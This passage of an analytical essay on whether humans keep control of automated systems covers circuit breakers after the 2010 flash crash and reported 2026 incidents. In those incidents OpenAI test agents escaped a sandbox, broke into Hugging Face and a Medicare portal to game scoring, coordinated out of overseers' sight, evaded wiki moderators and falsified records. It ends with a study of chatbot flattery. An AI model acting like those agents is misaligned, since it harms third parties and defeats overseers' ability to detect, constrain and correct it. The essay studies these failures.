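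Exchanges and regulators then regained some control. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from what they had been shortly before, but a sale at half the earlier price still stood. The United States already had circuit breakers, rules introduced after 1987 that halt the whole market when prices fall too far, but the fall in 2010 wasn't quite large enough to trigger them. In June 2010 regulators approved a new rule that paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if their price moved by 10% within five minutes. They later tightened the market-wide rules, which halted trading on four days in March 2020.

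A circuit breaker gives people back two of the things on Nyholm's list, the chance to see what is happening and the chance to intervene. It doesn't give anyone control over the price, and in March 2020 shares often kept falling after the pause. It is automatic because no official could act quickly enough, so the control is indirect and people have to exercise most of it in advance by choosing the limits. This is a good example of Di Nucci's point, because regulators now have more control over sudden falls than they had on the morning of the crash, and they got it by delegating the first response to a machine.

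### People as instruments of trading systems

Demetis and Lee (2018), in *When Humans Using the IT Artifact Becomes IT Using the Human Artifact*, draw a much more sweeping conclusion from the same crash. (This is Allen Lee, a professor of information systems, not Edward Lee.) They argue that people once used technology as a tool, but that technology now forms a system of its own, and humans have become artifacts that this system shapes and uses.

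According to Tangermann's *Researcher Warns*, Demetis later told a wider public that such crashes can emerge from millions of algorithmic decisions that affect one another unpredictably, even without a bug in anyone's program. He added that the people who ran the trading system "had come to see human decisions as an obstacle to market efficiency".

In a market of this kind, a trader's judgement mostly causes delay. The firms still need people to supply money, write and repair the software and answer to regulators, but these people must do so in the way the system requires. A trader who sees that a price is absurd may have no chance to act on it. She causes trades without having guidance control over them, because the process that produces them doesn't respond to her reasons. It is fair to say that, at work, she is an instrument of the system.

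The claim that the *system* uses her is harder to accept. Using something as a tool normally means having a purpose for it, and a market has no purpose of its own. The investment firm wanted to sell its contracts and the high-frequency traders' owners wanted a profit, so if the trader is an instrument, she is theirs. Demetis and Lee could reply that the owners are instruments too, since they have to buy faster computers whenever their rivals do. But that is Marx's argument about factory owners and competition, and it depends on the market rather than the technology.

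The people who saw human decisions as an obstacle had also decided to remove them, which a mere artifact could not do. Demetis himself urges people to decide what they want from algorithms "while we still can", which would be pointless if humans and machines had already completely exchanged roles. In May 2010, the trading machines were subject to another machine, which people at the exchange had set up beforehand to interrupt them.

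## Whether lost control can be recovered: the evidence of 2025 and 2026

In the stock market crash of May 2010, people regained some control within minutes. In the summer of 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into other organisations' computers. In one case OpenAI took eight days to notice, and in another the victim didn't find out for twelve weeks.

People who hold the future-event reading say that humans can correct failures like these but could not correct a takeover. People who hold the present-tense reading reply that control is already incomplete if nobody can use it in time, or if using it would cause too great a loss.

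Stopping a system takes more than an off switch, as Wiener's factory owner learned too late. People have the *technical* ability if the switch works, and the *institutional* ability if someone learns in time that something is wrong and has the authority to act. They must also be *willing* to stop the system when this costs money or lets a rival get ahead.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, in an environment that should have had no internet access and with some of the usual safeguards deliberately switched off. The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI writes in its technical report that nobody intended this and that a research model it never meant to release did most of it.

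The agents were trying to cheat in the test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test would be scored, but they gained nothing from it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents already had the answers they needed but wrongly believed that the scoring program would reject them.

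Some agents stopped working on their own tasks to collect passwords and access that might help the group. Bostrom expects similar behavior from machines with almost any goal, although these agents were pursuing a good score and not power for its own sake. Others read the message board, judged that the attack was wrong and did not take part.

OpenAI's technical report gives these dates for what happened before it understood the problem:

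| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission and left messages for one another | One team saw some of this |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's internal network | Staff traced an alert to the test, but those on call advised that they didn't need to stop it |
| 4 and 5 July | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | Took the service offline and closed the weaknesses it had found |
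| 8 July | Reached the internet again | Had restarted the tests the day before |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Didn't notice |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters | Began to investigate after an alert |

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected its own agents with the attack only on 20 July, after they had turned against its own network.

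It is less clear what ended the attack. Dubach, a blogger who went through the published reports, writes that Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. But METR found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, and it doesn't know why they ended. So people may have been only partly responsible for stopping the attack. The agents stayed active inside OpenAI for another six days, until OpenAI shut down the test. By 25 July it had stopped all work with the main model, and four days later it shut down a related model it had missed.

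So OpenAI had the technical ability to stop its agents, and they stopped when it used that ability fully. Its partial correction on 5 July failed within three days because the correction fixed only particular weaknesses and the people in charge didn't know about the message board. OpenAI mainly lacked the institutional ability to stop the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In July it already monitored many of its other systems, but not these tests.

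### Medicare and a German wiki

The Australian case involved a single agent and a much longer delay. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one government body. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data there. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed.

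OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of past agent runs. It did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tips from the public. The agency's staff read the email the next afternoon, twelve weeks after the breach, and the prime minister's office heard more than a week later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September and said the agent was not believed to have accessed any personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

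Nobody detected this agent while it was operating. OpenAI found no sign that it had set up lasting access, so there was apparently nothing left to stop by the time anyone knew. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, and that it should have told the victims much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI has now told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

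Fortune (2026) reports that AI agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German wiki that anyone can edit, using its pages to swap tips on cheating and on hiding from human monitors. The site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, but one agent responded by posting a way round the deletions on a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site. The moderators had been unable to stop it themselves, and apparently only OpenAI could. OpenAI later acknowledged the "wiki incident", which its officials had known about for weeks, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The company said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such incidents.

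Whether humans could stop these agents depends on which humans we mean. OpenAI could stop all of them once it knew about them. Hugging Face could shut them out of its own systems, the moderators could only slow them down, and Services Australia never had the chance to try.

### The pauses

OpenAI also paused some of its own training in August and moved staff and money to safety, as Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models OpenAI planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of the month. OpenAI said that these measures had come at significant cost and had delayed its research.

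In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. This time OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments. They succeeded in several ways, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

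The pauses are the best evidence of willingness, since OpenAI gave up time it could have spent getting ahead of its rivals. But the company decided for itself when each pause should end, and outsiders couldn't fully check its repairs. In October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that their review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the reviewers hadn't verified this.

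A longer pause would test a company's willingness to stop much harder. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to become as capable as its own soon. If it stopped alone, it would fall behind without removing the danger, like a parcel firm that switched off its pace-setting software while its four rivals kept theirs. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September for a more cautious pace and more cooperation. None of this shows that competition ended either pause. Eleven days is too short to tell how long a company would hold out while its rivals caught up.

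### Who else could stop them

After the July attack, OpenAI changed its rules on who can stop a run. When staff receive one of the most severe alerts, they are now supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June the people on call let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, being unsure would be enough reason to stop. OpenAI eventually wants machines to shut down severe cases automatically. That would be another circuit breaker, and it too could respond only to dangers that somebody has taught it to recognise.

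People outside the companies have much less ability to intervene. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI by invitation, and OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from their report. They say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They had so many long transcripts that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR has since called for independent investigations in which researchers have deep access to the company's models and records. The Decoder reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so it would do more to prevent the next incident than to stop the current one.

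Governments are only beginning to build this ability. Australia is considering a law that would make companies report such incidents, and OpenAI says it would welcome one. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that it knew its safeguards were inadequate and kept testing advanced models anyway. The state also alleges that OpenAI's own investigation found at least 80 cases of agents acting outside their limits, according to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*. OpenAI rejects the accusations as presented and says the suit singles it out for a problem the whole industry faces. No court has ruled on the accusations. If a court ordered OpenAI to change how it tests its models and OpenAI complied, that would be better evidence of public control than a pause the company chose for itself.

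### How the two sides read the record

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in November that "significant loss of control events" are already happening. OpenAI calls the July attack a "warning shot" and writes that its models might now make loss of control possible. They disagree partly about what the term means. Russell's view fits the definition of a United Nations scientific panel, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, under which humans have lost control if they cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. OpenAI couldn't reliably constrain its agents in July. But the *International AI Safety Report* also requires that control be extremely costly or impossible to regain, and OpenAI regained it within days of finding out. Looking for further incidents has cost more than $500,000 a day, but the company can afford that.

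Russell also said that the agents took control of "a large part of OpenAI". That goes further than the company's account, in which the agents gained administrator access to a research cluster but didn't affect customers' data or OpenAI's products.

Those who see loss of control as a future event can point out that the agents stopped when OpenAI shut them down. Their opponents can reply that the shutdown came late, and that in the Medicare case it never came. Ritika Verma of the Institute for Security and Technology takes roughly this position. Her *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) argues that people can't control what they can't see, and that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI systems can do.

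Her point also weakens the first side's evidence. People can list only the incidents that somebody has discovered, and discovery is usually what leads to correction. The list would therefore consist mostly of corrected failures even if many others had gone unnoticed. OpenAI has found many incidents by searching its old records, which is a reassuring sign of diligence but suggests that its alarms missed a good deal at the time. There are some signs of improvement. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that only a few weeks earlier an agent had written scripts for secretly copying outgoing emails to someone with no right to them, though it never ran them. But one faster disclosure is weak evidence of a trend, and OpenAI isn't certain why the agent wrote the scripts.

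The July attack also casts doubt on the assumption that people would recognise a takeover. News of an attack by an unknown AI agent had been public for four days before OpenAI worked out that the agents were its own. People can also suspect a takeover when there is none. When technical failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority in November, the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on a contact's view that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* traces the failures to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and the installation of a router, and says nobody has reported evidence of anything malicious.

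These incidents don't show whether people could correct a far more capable system. The July agents were pursuing a test score, and they left thousands of messages where people could later read them. But some of them worked on ways to falsify the records of what they had done, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A system that did this well would undermine the institutional ability to stop it before anyone had a reason to try the technical ability. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". Amodei thinks that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That would come much closer to the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, because people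 would have to remove the agents from a huge number of machines with different owners. This is a forecast, though, and the July agents did nothing on that scale.

### Everyday use

For most people, handing control to AI means asking a chatbot what to do. In *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to believe something false, adopt moral judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Some users, for example, had Claude write their romantic messages, including the emojis, and tell them how many hours to wait. They apparently sent the messages word for word.

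One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of people's ratings, but this is a loose measure of agreement because the scale has only four levels.

Severe cases were rare. About 1 conversation in 1,300 could have seriously distorted the user's beliefs, and the other two kinds were rarer still. But the researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that could seriously distort someone's beliefs. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software development.

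These figures describe what a conversation *could* do to someone. In about 1 conversation in 2,100, the researchers found signs that a user had actually come to hold distorted beliefs, and in about 1 in 5,600, that a user had acted against her own values. Some users, for instance, sent a message that Claude had drafted and later told Claude that the words weren't really theirs. These rates are probably too low because, as with OpenAI's agents, researchers can count only the cases they find, and someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never go back to tell it.

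The study can't show that people are losing control of their lives to AI. It looks at single conversations, so it can't follow anyone over time, and it doesn't compare Claude's advice with what a friend or a horoscope would have said. Recovery depends on whether people can still judge for themselves, but the study measures only what happens to their beliefs and actions. The user who regretted her message had evidently kept some of that ability. Among conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but this may only reflect a change in who gave ratings.

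A chatbot's user can stop at any time by closing the window, but she may not want to. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them more often than to conversations in general. They may have enjoyed the flattery, since agreeing with people was the most common way Claude risked distorting their beliefs. But the researchers also suggest that people may have a lasting wish to defer to someone else. If so, these users have handed over control rather than lost it, and they could take it back as long as they can still manage without the chatbot.
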